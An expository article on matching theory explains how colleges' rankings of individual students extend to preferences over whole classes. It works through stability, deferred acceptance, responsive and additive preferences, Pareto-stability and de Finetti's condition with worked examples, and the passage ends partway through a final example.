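# How colleges' rankings of students extend to rankings of whole classes, and what this means for stable and Pareto-stable admissions

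## The college admissions problem and the comparison it leaves out

The college admissions problem is a mathematical model of a market in which each student wants a place at one college and each college wants several students. Both sides care whom they get, and prices don't determine who goes where. The task is to find an assignment that no student and college would both want to break to match with each other. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). By the time the economist Alvin Roth surveyed the field in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), clearinghouses using methods like Gale and Shapley's matched most American doctors to their first jobs and placed pupils in Boston's public schools and New York City's high schools.

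A college that admits several students may well care about the class as a whole, but Gale and Shapley's model contains only each college's ranking of individual students. Later economists have mostly extended these rankings to whole classes in two ways. Some assume that a college always likes a class better when a better-ranked student replaces a worse-ranked one, a condition called responsiveness. Others assign a number to each student and add up the numbers for each class. Both approaches add assumptions to the original model, and a surprising amount can be proved without them.

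### Students, colleges and stability

Gale and Shapley started from an admissions office with more applicants than places. If the office makes only as many offers as it has places, some students will go elsewhere and leave places empty. If it makes more, it has to guess where else its applicants have applied, how they rank those colleges, and which of those colleges will admit them. The applicants have to guess too. A student who tells a college that it is her third choice may hurt her chances there, and a student on a waiting list has to decide whether to accept a sure place elsewhere or keep waiting. To avoid this guesswork, Gale and Shapley proposed collecting everyone's rankings and using them to assign all the students at once.

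Each college has a quota, the largest number of students it can take. Each student ranks the colleges she would rather attend than be unassigned, and these colleges are acceptable to her. Each college ranks the students it would rather admit than leave a seat empty, and these students are acceptable to it. A college's individual ranking is its ordering of individual students and the empty seat. Gale and Shapley allowed no ties, so an applicant who cannot choose between two colleges must still list them in some order.

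An assignment sends each student to at most one college and gives no college more students than its quota. A college's class is the set of students assigned to it.

Gale and Shapley gave an example with two students and two colleges in which each student's favourite college prefers the other student. No assignment gives all four their first choice, so Gale and Shapley settled on a weaker requirement, stability. A student and a college form a blocking pair if the student prefers that college to her current match and the college either prefers her to one of its students or has a free seat and finds her acceptable. The two would then depart from the assignment, with the college admitting her and, if it is full, letting a less preferred student go. An assignment is stable if it has no blocking pair and gives no student or college an unacceptable match.

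The 1962 definition covers only cases where one student displaces another. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth, 1985) also covers free seats by treating each one as an extra entry in the class, which an acceptable student can displace just as she would displace a weaker classmate.

### Deferred acceptance with five students

Gale and Shapley devised a procedure called deferred acceptance to find a stable assignment. Each student first applies to her favourite college among those that find her acceptable. Each college puts its best applicants, up to its quota, on a waiting list and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, and each college chooses again from its waiting list and the new applicants. This repeats until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. The colleges then admit the students on their waiting lists.

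Take two colleges, North and South, with two seats each, and five students. Everyone finds everyone acceptable. Ana and Eli prefer North; Ben, Cora and Dev prefer South. The colleges have these individual rankings:

| College | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev | Eli |
| South | Ana | Cora | Ben | Dev | Eli |

In the first round, Ana and Eli apply to North, which has room for both. Ben, Cora and Dev apply to South, which keeps Cora and Ben and rejects Dev. In the second round, Dev applies to North, which now has three candidates for two seats. North ranks Dev above Eli, so it drops Eli. In the third round, Eli applies to South, which rejects him because it ranks both of its students above him. No one has any applications left to make, so North admits Ana and Dev, South admits Cora and Ben, and Eli has no place.

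Eli's short stay on North's list shows why colleges defer acceptance. If North had admitted him permanently in the first round, Dev would have been left unplaced, even though North prefers Dev to Eli and Dev prefers North to no college. Dev and North would have formed a blocking pair.

The result is stable. Ana, Ben and Cora have their first choices, so they have no reason to move. Dev would rather be at South, but South ranks both of its students above him. Eli would accept either college, but both rank him last.

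The argument carries over to any number of students and colleges. If a student prefers some college to her final assignment, and that college finds her acceptable, she must have applied there earlier and been rejected because its list was full of students it ranked higher. A full list stays full and changes only when a higher-ranked student replaces a lower-ranked one, so the college still prefers everyone on its final list to her. The procedure must end because no student applies to the same college twice. Gale and Shapley also proved that each student does at least as well under deferred acceptance as under any other stable assignment.

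In this example, South had to know only that it prefers Cora and Ben each to Dev, and North that it prefers Dev to Eli. Neither college compared one pair of students with another. The search for blocking pairs doesn't require this either, because it only compares one student with another student or with an empty seat. The rule that a college holds its highest-ranked applicants relies on the tacit assumption that the two best individual students also make the best available pair, but this is far less than a ranking of all pairs.

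### First and fourth, or second and third?

North has its 1st and 4th choices. Would it rather have its 2nd and 3rd, Ben and Cora?

Ana is better than Ben, but Dev is worse than Cora, and the individual ranking does not show by how much. Ana might be far better than the other four, or the top three might be nearly equal and Dev far worse. Positions do not measure these gaps, so the two pairs need not be equally good even though their positions add up to the same total (1 + 4 and 2 + 3). A college that judges a class by its best student would choose Ana and Dev, while one that judges a class by its weakest student would choose Ben and Cora. Either college could have submitted the same list as North, and deferred acceptance would have run the same way. The model does not determine which pair North prefers because it leaves out group preferences, which are colleges' orderings of whole classes.

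South, which has its 2nd and 3rd choices, faces the reverse question of whether it would prefer Ana and Dev, its 1st and 4th. Suppose the two colleges exchange classes. If North judges a class by its weakest student and South by its best, both colleges gain. If North goes by the best and South by the weakest, both lose. If they judge the same way, one gains at the other's expense. The individual rankings are the same in every case. The exchange would not be stable, because Ana would go back to North, but it is still reasonable to ask whether the colleges would prefer it, and answering that requires group preferences.

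Roth ran into this difficulty in 1985. He had earlier studied what Gale and Shapley called the marriage problem, the special case in which everyone on both sides seeks a single partner, and had proved that no outcome, stable or unstable, is better for every man than the best stable outcome for the men. He wanted to know whether the same holds for colleges, but the claim could not be stated in the existing model, which specified colleges' preferences over students but not over outcomes. Roth called this "a subtle kind of incompleteness" in the traditional formulation. After adding the missing preferences, he used an example with three colleges to show that the theorem fails for colleges.

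Other economists had missed the gap, and Roth said he had too. They treated college admissions as the marriage problem with more seats. They usually replaced a two-seat college with two one-seat copies, each with the college's ranking of individual students. This works well for finding stable assignments. But when North and South exchange classes, one copy of North does worse, getting Ben instead of Ana, while the other does better, getting Cora instead of Dev. The copies give no way to tell whether the gain outweighs the loss for North as a whole.

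The gap probably went unnoticed for so long because comparisons among stable assignments do not reveal it. Roth observed that the stable assignment that is best for the colleges gives each of them its highest-ranked students from among all those it could get in any stable assignment, so colleges face no trade-offs there. Gale and Shapley could therefore write of a "college optimal" assignment without explaining how a college compares classes. That explanation is needed when one of the assignments is unstable, or when a change in the rules moves a college from one class to another. *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions* (2026), for example, examines whether a college that changes the order in which it fills its seats gets a more favourable set of students by each of its own criteria. Answering that question requires a rule for when one set is more favourable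 than another.

*Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize that Roth and Shapley shared, notes that Gale and Shapley did not formally specify preferences over sets. It credits later work with doing so, citing Roth's 1985 article. Even so, the later assumption is sometimes attributed to the original paper. *College Admissions with Scholarship* (2026), for example, says that Gale and Shapley "assumed colleges have responsive preferences", a condition that their text never states. This does little harm where only stability is at stake, but it may leave the impression that responsiveness fully determines how a college ranks whole classes from how it ranks students. As Roth pointed out, a college with responsive preferences can still prefer its 1st and 4th choices to its 2nd and 3rd, or the reverse.

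### Ties and efficiency

The same difficulty affects questions of efficiency, most visibly when rankings contain ties, meaning that a student or a college likes two options equally. A Pareto improvement is a change of assignment that leaves every student and college at least as well off and makes at least one of them strictly better off. With ties, a stable assignment can still allow a Pareto improvement.

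Erdil and Ergin (2017), in *Two-Sided Matching with Indifferences*, gave a small case with two workers and two firms, each firm having one position. One worker is indifferent between the firms and has a job at firm A, which is indifferent between the workers. The other worker has a job at firm B but prefers A, and B would prefer the worker at A. There is no blocking pair, because both members of a blocking pair have to gain strictly. Yet if the workers swap jobs, the second worker and firm B are better off and nobody is worse off. Sotomayor (2008), in *The Pareto-Stability Concept Is a Natural Solution Concept for Discrete Matching Markets*, argued that one should not expect an assignment like the original one to last, since those who stand to gain can arrange the exchange and the others have no reason to refuse. She proposed to require Pareto-stability: the assignment must be stable and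 open to no Pareto improvement. (Where ties are allowed, the literature usually calls stability in the present sense "weak stability".)

A firm with one position compares only individual workers, but a firm with several also has sets of workers to compare. Erdil and Ergin noted that individual rankings are enough to check whether an assignment is stable, but that any analysis of welfare requires more information about how firms rank sets of workers. For the same reason, Domaniç, Lam and Plaxton (2017), in *Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Mechanisms for Two-Sided Matching with Indifferences*, gave every college a group preference before defining when one assignment is a Pareto improvement on another.

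Suppose now that Ana, Ben and Cora are indifferent between the two colleges, and that the five-student example is otherwise unchanged. The assignment of Ana and Dev to North and of Cora and Ben to South is still stable. If the colleges exchange classes again, this time Dev gains and no student loses. The exchange is therefore a Pareto improvement if North likes Ben and Cora at least as well as Ana and Dev, and South likes Ana and Dev at least as well as Cora and Ben. Any other rearrangement either leaves one of these four students without a place or gives one of the colleges a worse student in exchange for a better one. So whether the original assignment is Pareto-stable depends on how each college compares its 1st and 4th choices with its 2nd and 3rd.

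## Responsive preferences: comparing classes that differ by one student

When a blocking pair breaks up an assignment, the college's class changes by one student, who either takes someone's place or fills an empty seat. The usual way of linking group preferences to individual rankings, which Roth introduced in 1985, starts from these two changes. He called a college's group preference responsive to its individual ranking if, of any two classes that differ in only one student, the college prefers the one with the student it ranks higher. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) calls this "a standard assumption".

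North ranks Cora above Dev. If its group preference is responsive, North prefers adding Cora to adding Dev, whoever else is in the class. It must then prefer Ana and Cora to Ana and Dev, Ben and Cora to Ben and Dev, and Cora alone to Dev alone.

### Swaps, empty seats and the quota

Write s ≻ t if the college ranks student s above student t, and s ≻ ∅ if it ranks s above an empty seat. Write A ▷ B if it prefers class A to class B. The group preference of a college with quota q is responsive if two conditions hold for every class A of at most q students and every student s outside A:

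1. (Swap) If t is in A and s ≻ t, then (A ∖ {t}) ∪ {s} ▷ A.
2. (Empty seat) If A has fewer than q students and s ≻ ∅, then A ∪ {s} ▷ A.

Roth needed only the swap condition because he counted empty seats as entries in the class. His wording covers only changes in which a student joins the class, but later authors also apply the condition when a student leaves a seat empty. For example, a proof in *The Role of Precedence Order in Matching with Multi-Criteria Admissions* uses responsiveness to conclude that a college is better off without a student it finds unacceptable.

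The empty-seat condition needs stating because whether it holds depends on what a set stands for. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), starts with an object x that is better than an object y. If the set {x, y} means that chance will pick one of the two, then adding y to x makes things worse, because anyone would rather have x for certain. A college gets all the students in its class, so a second acceptable student is a gain.

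*On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (2015) points out that adding an acceptable student improves a class only while the college has a free seat. Authors handle this quota in different ways. Roth's colleges compare only classes they could be assigned. In *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences* (2022), by Bonifacio, Juarez and colleagues, a firm ranks every set of workers, with all sets larger than its quota below the empty set. Erdil and Ergin define responsiveness for sets of any size and apply the quota to the assignments. A two-seat college then has preferences over classes of three, but these never matter because no assignment gives it three students. The choice of approach doesn't affect how a college compares classes within its quota.

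Ties require more care. Let s ≽ t mean that the college likes s at least as well as t, and let A ⊵ B mean the same for classes. Erdil and Ergin require that, for any class A and any s and t outside it,

A ∪ {s} ⊵ A ∪ {t} if and only if s ≽ t,

where s or t may also be an empty seat. The words "only if" are essential. Without them, a college that liked all classes equally would count as responsive, whatever it thought of the students. With them, a better student always makes a strictly better class, and an equally good student makes an equally good one. Bonifacio and colleagues write these out as two separate requirements and show that they amount to the same thing. Domaniç and colleagues use the same conditions but don't insist that the group preference be complete, so their colleges may leave some pairs of classes uncompared. They also allow a college to be indifferent between admitting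 a student and leaving a seat empty, which Erdil and Ergin rule out.

### Four applicants for two seats

How much does responsiveness settle? Suppose Eli has not applied to North, and number the other four by North's ranking: Ana is 1, Ben 2, Cora 3 and Dev 4. North can fill its two seats in six ways. Single swaps put them in this order:

{1,2} ▷ {1,3} ▷ {1,4} and {2,3} ▷ {2,4} ▷ {3,4}

Here {1,3} is better than both {1,4} and {2,3}, and both are better than {2,4}. Group preferences are transitive, meaning that a college which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Chaining swaps therefore lets us compare classes that have no student in common. North prefers {1,2} to {3,4}, for instance, because it gains by replacing 3 with 2 and gains again by replacing 4 with 1.

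The six pairs give fifteen comparisons, and chains of swaps settle all but one, the choice North faced earlier between {1,4} and {2,3}. To get from {2,3} to {1,4}, North has to replace 2 with 1, which is an improvement, and 3 with 4, which is a loss. Responsiveness doesn't determine whether the improvement outweighs the loss.

Khare and Roy (2025), in *Characterizing Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Non-Responsive Couples*, use the same example with doctors and hospitals. In their main model all hospitals rank individual doctors identically, as they might if they went by scores in a common examination. Even so, one hospital may prefer the first and fourth doctors while another prefers the second and third. (Their formal condition is stronger than Roth's, because it also covers exchanges of whole groups. If one of their hospitals prefers {1,4} to {2,3} and has a third position, it must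 prefer {1,4,5} to {2,3,5}. Roth's condition doesn't require this.)

More comparisons stay open once North considers leaving a seat empty. Suppose it finds all four applicants acceptable, and add the four one-student classes and the empty class. The empty class comes last, and the one-student classes follow the individual ranking. A pair is better than a single student if its best member is at least as good as that student. {2,4}, for example, is better than {2} because it has an extra student, and {2} is better than {3}. But if both members of the pair rank below the single student, North has to choose between one better student and two weaker ones, and responsiveness does not tell it which to take. This happens in four cases:

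- {1} against {2,3}
- {1} against {2,4}
- {1} against {3,4}
- {2} against {3,4}

Together with {1,4} against {2,3}, that leaves five undecided comparisons out of 55. Some answers settle others. If North prefers Ana alone to Ben and Cora, it must also prefer her to the two weaker pairs, {2,4} and {3,4}. It must also prefer {1,4} to {2,3}, since adding Dev to Ana improves the class. Twelve combinations of answers are consistent, so there are twelve responsive group preferences without ties that share the same individual ranking.

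A college's group preference, by contrast, determines its ranking of individual students. Roth noted that we can recover this ranking from how the college ranks classes with a single student.

Two of the possible group preferences resemble those of the colleges described earlier, which judge a class by its best student or by its weakest. Neither rule is responsive by itself, because it ignores the other student. A college that looked only at the best student, for example, would like {1,2} and {1,4} equally, but a responsive college must prefer {1,2}. The rules become responsive if the college uses the other student to break such ties. *Preference Extension Rules for Ranking Sets of Alternatives with a Fixed Cardinality* shows that if the names of the alternatives must also make no difference, the only responsive rules for sets of a fixed size are a class of lexicographic rules, which compare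 sets at one rank first and go on to another rank only if there is a tie. This added requirement is a strong one for a college. North might choose the first- and fourth-ranked students from one group of four because the first is brilliant, and the second and third from another group because the fourth is weak. These preferences are responsive, but they violate the requirement about names.

### The comparisons that every responsive preference shares

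Someone who knows only North's individual ranking can still be sure of 50 of the 55 comparisons. Erdil and Ergin call the relation made up of such comparisons the minimal responsive extension. It ranks class A at least as high as class B if every complete responsive preference with the given individual ranking does. Domaniç and colleagues define the same relation as a responsive relation that contains no smaller responsive relation. *The Temporary Exchange Problem* (2018) applies the idea outside college admissions, to agents who care about both the house they get and the tenant in their own house. Its "responsive set extension" relates two outcomes only when one is unambiguously at least as good.

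The minimal responsive extension is usually incomplete, and a missing comparison is different from a tie. A tie between {1,4} and {2,3} would mean that North is willing to exchange either class for the other. When the extension doesn't compare them, North may strongly prefer one, but we can't tell from its ranking of individual students whether it does.

Erdil and Ergin showed that a simple test finds what all responsive preferences share without checking each one, which would be impractical for all but the smallest colleges. The test starts with a list of each class's members, with empty seats added to the shorter list until both have the same length. Class A is at least as good as class B in the minimal responsive extension exactly when the entries can be paired one-to-one so that each entry of A is at least as good as its partner in B.

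It is enough to test one pairing, which sorts both lists from best to worst and matches best with best, second with second, and so on. If any pairing works, this one does. For example, in a working pairing the top three entries of B have three different partners in A that are at least as good, so A's third-best entry must be at least as good as B's.

A college has three seats and ranks six acceptable applicants from 1 (best) to 6. Sorting the classes {1,3,5} and {3,4,6} by rank and pairing their students in order gives 1 and 3, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The first class has the higher-ranked student in every pair, so each swap from the second class to the first is an improvement, and every responsive college with this ranking prefers {1,3,5}.

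Erdil and Ergin say it is straightforward to verify that a successful pairing guarantees this. The plan is to start with B and replace each member with its partner from A, one at a time, so that the class never gets worse. But in the example, a college that began by replacing student 4 with student 3 would admit student 3 twice.

To avoid this, one can first pair every student who belongs to both classes with herself. Suppose the test pairs such a student x, as a member of A, with b from B, and, as a member of B, with a from A. Then a ≽ x and x ≽ b, so a ≽ b, and the test still succeeds if x is paired with herself and a with b. After repeating this for each shared student, every remaining pair consists of a student only in A and a student only in B. In the example, 3 now goes with 3, 1 with 4, and 5 with 6.

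The college can now make the replacements in any order. If both partners are students, the college swaps one student for another who is at least as good. If the entry from B is an empty seat, the college fills it with a student it likes at least as well as an empty seat. If the entry from A is an empty seat, the college drops a student it likes no better than an empty seat. Responsiveness ensures that none of these steps makes the class worse, and no step makes it larger than the larger of the two original classes, so it stays within the quota. By transitivity, A is at least as good as B. In the example, the college goes from {3,4,6} to {1,3,6} and then to {1,3,5}, and each step improves the class.

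When the test fails, responsive colleges can disagree. Suppose, for example, that A's third-best entry is worse than B's. Then at least three entries of B are at least as good as B's third-best, while at most two entries of A are. A college that cares above all about how many of its seats meet that standard will prefer B. It can still be responsive, as long as it gives a little weight to all the other differences between students. Erdil and Ergin construct such a college by assigning a value to each student and adding up the values.

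The test also fails in both directions for {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}, because the first class has the better top student and the second has the better lowest-ranked student. Student 3 is in both classes and cancels out, leaving {1,5} against {2,4}. This again compares the first and fourth of four students with the second and third.

Empty seats are compared in the same way, so to compare {1,3} with {2,4,5}, add an empty seat to the first class. Student 1 is better than 2, and 3 is better than 4, but an empty seat is worse than 5, so the comparison is undecided. If the college found 5 unacceptable, {1,3} would pass the test, so every responsive college would prefer it.

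The share of comparisons that responsiveness leaves undecided grows quickly with the size of the market. If a college has no ties and compares only full classes, the share is 1 in 15 for four applicants and two seats, 35 in 190 for six applicants and three seats, and 12,474 in 31,626, or about two-fifths, for ten applicants and five seats.

### What the condition assumes, and what it saves

Responsiveness assumes that a college's ranking of two students never depends on their classmates. Suppose Ana and Ben are mathematicians and Cora is a historian. North might rank Ben above Cora and yet prefer Ana and Cora to Ana and Ben, because it wants one student from each field. Responsive preferences rule this out. They also rule out turning down a better student because she would work badly with the rest of the class. Real admissions offices may well have such preferences. Hafalir, Kojima and colleagues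 (2023), in *Design on Matroids*, give the example of administrators who want a diverse class as well as the most highly qualified students. Barberà and colleagues observe that different assumptions about preferences over sets lead to very different conclusions about matching.

In return, colleges have far less to report. A college with ten seats has 184,756 possible full classes if twenty students apply, and more than thirty million if thirty apply. An admissions office couldn't rank all of those classes, but it can rank twenty or thirty students. Vuorinen notes in a doctoral thesis that New York City schools can submit only a strict ranking of individual students, which keeps the algorithm simple.

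Roth described a college's ranking of individual students as a summary of its full preferences. Stability depends only on this summary, so colleges don't need to report anything more if the only goal is to find a stable assignment.

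## Additive utilities, and responsive preferences that no sum can reproduce

North's ranking of individual students doesn't determine whether it prefers Ana and Dev to Ben and Cora as a class, but assigning each student a number can. Suppose North values Ana at 10, Ben at 6, Cora at 5 and Dev at 4, and judges a class by its total. Then Ana and Dev are worth 14 and Ben and Cora 11, so North prefers Ana and Dev. If the values are instead 10, 9, 8 and 1, North ranks the four students in the same order, but the totals are 11 and 17, so it prefers Ben and Cora.

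Domaniç and colleagues define group preferences of this kind as follows. A college attaches a utility u(s) to each student s, and an empty seat has utility zero. Write u(A) for the sum of the utilities of the students in class A. Then

A ⊵ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B).

A group preference is additive if some choice of utilities produces it in this way. The utilities fit an individual ranking if higher-ranked students have higher utilities and equally ranked students have equal utilities. Because the empty seat is worth zero, students the college ranks above it have positive utilities and those ranked below it have negative ones.

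Every additive group preference is complete and transitive, because it ranks classes by their totals, which are numbers. It is also responsive. For any class A and two students s and t outside it, the totals of A ∪ {s} and A ∪ {t} differ by u(s) − u(t), whoever is in A, so the college prefers the class with the student it ranks higher and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Adding s to A changes the total by u(s), which is positive exactly when s is acceptable.

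### What the numbers mean

If North adds up utilities, it prefers {1,4} to {2,3} when u(1) − u(2) is larger than u(3) − u(4), that is, when Ana's lead over Ben is bigger than Cora's lead over Dev. A college that knows these gaps in utility can judge any exchange of whole classes, which is why sums matter for Pareto-stability.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change any comparison between classes. Adding or subtracting the same amount for every student doesn't change comparisons between classes of the same size, but it can change comparisons between classes of different sizes. With utilities 10, 6, 5 and 4, North prefers Ben and Cora together (11) to Ana alone (10). Subtracting 3 from each utility makes North prefer Ana alone (7) to Ben and Cora (5). So the utilities have to measure how much better each student is than an empty seat, as well as how the students compare with one another.

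Additive utilities cannot be compared between colleges. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) makes this point about people who divide goods using artificial money. Without real money, there is no common unit of value, so a value of 10 for one person need not mean the same as a value of 10 for another.

Some matching algorithms need utilities even when colleges report only rankings. Domaniç and colleagues suggest setting a student's utility to the number of options, including the empty seat, that the student is at least as good as, minus the same count for the empty seat. This gives North's four acceptable applicants utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The classes {1,4} and {2,3} then both total 5, so the formula treats North as indifferent between them even if North strongly prefers one. They say that there are other ways to assign utilities, and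 that a different assignment can lead to a different outcome.

If a college knows its utilities, reporting them takes little effort, because it needs only one number for each student. And as long as seats are the only limit, the class with the highest total simply consists of the highest-ranked acceptable students, up to the quota. (A limited scholarship budget can change this.)

### Lexicographic preferences

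A college may care more about one outstanding student than about any number of good ones, and a sum can seem a poor fit for such a preference. Babaioff and colleagues call a preference lexicographic if it favors whichever of two sets contains the best item that they don't share. Someone with this preference would trade all her items for a single one she ranks higher than all of them.

They show that this too can be written as a sum, if the utilities fall steeply enough. Suppose the lowest-ranked acceptable student has a utility of 1, and each other acceptable student has twice the utility of the one ranked just below. Each student is then worth more than all lower-ranked students together. North's utilities are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so it prefers Ana alone (8) to Ben and Cora together (6).

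A college that compares full classes by their weakest student, and uses the other student only to break ties, can also rank them by a sum. Here the gaps between utilities have to grow towards the bottom of the ranking. Utilities of 15, 14, 12 and 8, with gaps of 1, 2 and 4, put every pair without Dev above every pair with him. The lowest pair without him, {2,3}, sums to 26, and the highest pair with him, {1,4}, sums to 23.

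### What all the sums agree on

Additive preferences agree on exactly the comparisons that all complete responsive preferences share, even though they are only a special kind of responsive preference. These shared comparisons make up the minimal responsive extension, which ranks class A at least as high as class B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every additive utility u that fits the college's ranking of students.

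One direction is immediate. Additive preferences are complete and responsive, so they share whatever all complete responsive preferences share.

For the other direction, suppose the extension does not rank A at least as high as B. We need a utility that fits the ranking and gives B the higher total. The pairing test described earlier must then fail at some position, where B's entry, b, is better than A's, so more entries of B than of A are at least as good as b. Let L be the length of the two lists, including any empty seats added to the shorter one. Three steps now give the utility:

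1. Give the value 1 to everything at least as good as b, and 0 to everything else. B's total is now higher than A's by at least 1.
2. Add a small bonus that rises with the ranking, so that better students have strictly higher values. Keep each bonus between zero and some amount below 1/L. The bonuses in A then add up to less than 1, so B still has the higher total.
3. Subtract the empty seat's value from every value, so that an empty seat is worth zero. Both lists have L entries, so both totals change by the same amount.

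The resulting utility has one large jump, just below b, and only small differences elsewhere.

For example, a college with three seats and six acceptable applicants, ranked 1 to 6, may prefer either {1,3,5} or {2,3,4}. The lowest-ranked student is 5 in the first class and 4 in the second, so a large drop in utility between students 4 and 5 favours {2,3,4}. With utilities of 106, 105, 104, 103, 2 and 1, {2,3,4} totals 312 and {1,3,5} totals 212. A large drop between students 1 and 2 favours {1,3,5} instead. With utilities of 106, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, {1,3,5} totals 112 and {2,3,4} totals 12.

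Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, proved the same equivalence for people who share out objects that all of them want. They added a third test: for each object x, the better bundle must have at least as many objects as the other, counting only those at least as good as x. Someone who knows only the rankings can therefore compare a few counts to find out whether a person would envy another under any utilities that fit her ranking.

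For any comparison that responsiveness leaves open, utilities can therefore be chosen so that either class has the higher sum. With two seats and four acceptable applicants, each of the twelve responsive group preferences without ties can be represented by a sum of utilities. In general, though, some responsive preferences cannot be reproduced by any sum.

### Six applicants and three inequalities

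Now let six acceptable applicants apply for North's two seats, numbered from 1 (best) to 6. Suppose North has these preferences:

- {1,6} ▷ {3,4}
- {2,3} ▷ {1,5}
- {4,5} ▷ {2,6}

Responsiveness leaves each of these comparisons open. North can also hold all three at once, as this ranking of the fifteen pairs shows:

{1,2} ▷ {1,3} ▷ {1,4} ▷ {2,3} ▷ {1,5} ▷ {2,4} ▷ {1,6} ▷ {3,4} ▷ {2,5} ▷ {3,5} ▷ {4,5} ▷ {2,6} ▷ {3,6} ▷ {4,6} ▷ {5,6}

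Replacing a student in any pair with a better one moves the pair to the left, as responsiveness requires. The rest of the group preference ranks the single students in order, below all the pairs, and puts the empty class last. Babaioff and colleagues call preferences that always favour the larger set "leveled". Their example is political parties that share out ministries and care first about how many they get.

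No utilities can produce this ranking. If they did, they would satisfy

u(1) + u(6) > u(3) + u(4)
u(2) + u(3) > u(1) + u(5)
u(4) + u(5) > u(2) + u(6).

If we add the three inequalities, each of the six students' utilities appears once on each side, so the sum of all six would have to be greater than itself.

Rearranging the inequalities shows why they conflict. The first makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 4 and 6, the third makes the gap between 4 and 6 larger than the gap between 2 and 5, and the second makes the gap between 2 and 5 larger than the gap between 1 and 3. The gap between 1 and 3 would therefore have to be larger than itself. North's preferences over classes contain no such cycle, because North never compares gaps directly. A sum could reproduce any two of the three preferences, but not all three.

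Five applicants are enough if an empty seat replaces student 6. Removing 6 from every class in the long ranking above and adding the empty class at the end gives a responsive ranking of all classes of up to two students. The same three inequalities, with u(6) = 0, show that no sum of student utilities can reproduce this ranking. Five is the smallest number that works, since four acceptable applicants are never enough when there are two seats and no ties.

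The same obstruction appears in a different part of mathematics. *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* (Araujo, Black and colleagues, 2023) studies two lists of numbers and the order of all the sums that take one number from each list. A college would face this problem if it had to admit one scientist and one historian. If one list has only two entries, every order that respects both lists comes from some choice of numbers. With three entries in each list, some orders do not, and the paper's example is the six-student example in mirror image. The paper also proves that if the shorter list has at least three entries, the share of orders that sums can produce tends to zero as the longer list grows. Orders like the one in the six-student example, which no sum can reproduce, are therefore common when every possible order counts equally, though actual colleges may well have preferences closer to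 sums than an order picked at random.

### A fourth student who changes the answer

With three seats, two comparisons are enough to rule out a sum. Suppose North prefers Ana alone to Ben and Cora, but prefers Ben, Cora and Dev to Ana and Dev:

- {1} ▷ {2,3}
- {2,3,4} ▷ {1,4}

The first requires u(1) > u(2) + u(3). In the second, Dev is in both classes, so his utility cancels and leaves u(2) + u(3) > u(1), which contradicts the first. Babaioff and colleagues use a similar contradiction, with five items, to prove that some responsive preferences are not additive.

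These preferences can arise for ordinary reasons. North might have a seminar that runs only with three students. It then prefers any class of three to any smaller class, and otherwise compares classes lexicographically. Replacing a student with a better one always improves the class, and so does adding an acceptable student, so North's preferences over classes are responsive. North prefers Ana alone to Ben and Cora, because neither class is large enough for the seminar and Ana ranks highest. If Dev joins both classes, North prefers Ben, Cora and Dev to Ana and Dev, because only the class of three can hold the seminar.

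Responsiveness does not require North to keep preferring {1} to {2,3} when the same student joins both.

### De Finetti's condition

A stronger condition does require this. It comes from the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who wanted to know when judgements that one event is more likely than another can come from numerical probabilities. An event is a set of possible outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes, so he faced the same problem as a college that compares classes. Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, state his condition in terms of sets. For any A and B, and any C that has no member in common with either,

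A ⊵ B if and only if A ∪ C ⊵ B ∪ C.

A group preference is independent if it satisfies this condition for all classes within the quota. Students who belong to both classes then don't affect the comparison. Every independent group preference is responsive, which follows from taking A to be {s}, B to be {t} or the empty class, and C to be the rest of the class. North's preference in the seminar example is responsive but not independent, because adding Dev to both classes reverses North's ranking of them.

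*Additive preferences over sets* (2026) uses "responsiveness" for de Finetti's condition with C a single element, which differs from the matching theorists' condition. A reader who confused the two would wrongly conclude that the seminar example is impossible.

How much independence adds to responsiveness depends on the quota. With two seats it adds nothing, because C takes at least one seat and leaves room for at most one student in A and one in B. The six-student example has two seats, so it is independent as well as responsive, but still not additive.

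A third seat changes this, because North must then also compare classes of three. Suppose North is independent and prefers {2,3} to {1,5} and {1,6} to {3,4}. Adding 6 to both sides of the first comparison gives {2,3,6} ▷ {1,5,6}. Adding 5 to both sides of the second gives {1,5,6} ▷ {3,4,5}. So North prefers {2,3,6} to {3,4,5}, and removing 3 from both leaves {2,6} ▷ {4,5}. This contradicts the remaining preference in the example, {4,5} ▷ {2,6}.

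### Five elements without a sum

De Finetti conjectured that his conditions were enough to guarantee numerical probabilities, as *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a five-element example and found that no smaller one exists.

Edelman and colleagues give an easily checked version, adapted from work by Maclagan. In terms of students, it starts with five applicants worth 22, 20, 16, 10 and 7. These utilities rank all 32 sets of applicants without ties. Student 2, worth 20, ranks immediately above the pair {4,5}, worth 17. They then reverse only that preference, so that the college prefers {4,5} to {2}.

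To remain independent, the college must also reverse the preference wherever the same students join both sides:

| Added to both | Student 2's side | The side with 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 20 | 17 |
| student 3 | 36 | 33 |
| student 1 | 42 | 39 |
| students 1 and 3 | 58 | 55 |

No other set has a total between the two numbers in any row. Each reversal therefore exchanges two neighbours in the ranking and disturbs nothing else, so the new ranking is still transitive and independent. But it now contains these four preferences:

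- {4,5} ▷ {2}
- {2,5} ▷ {3,4}
- {2,4} ▷ {1,5}
- {1,3} ▷ {2,4,5}

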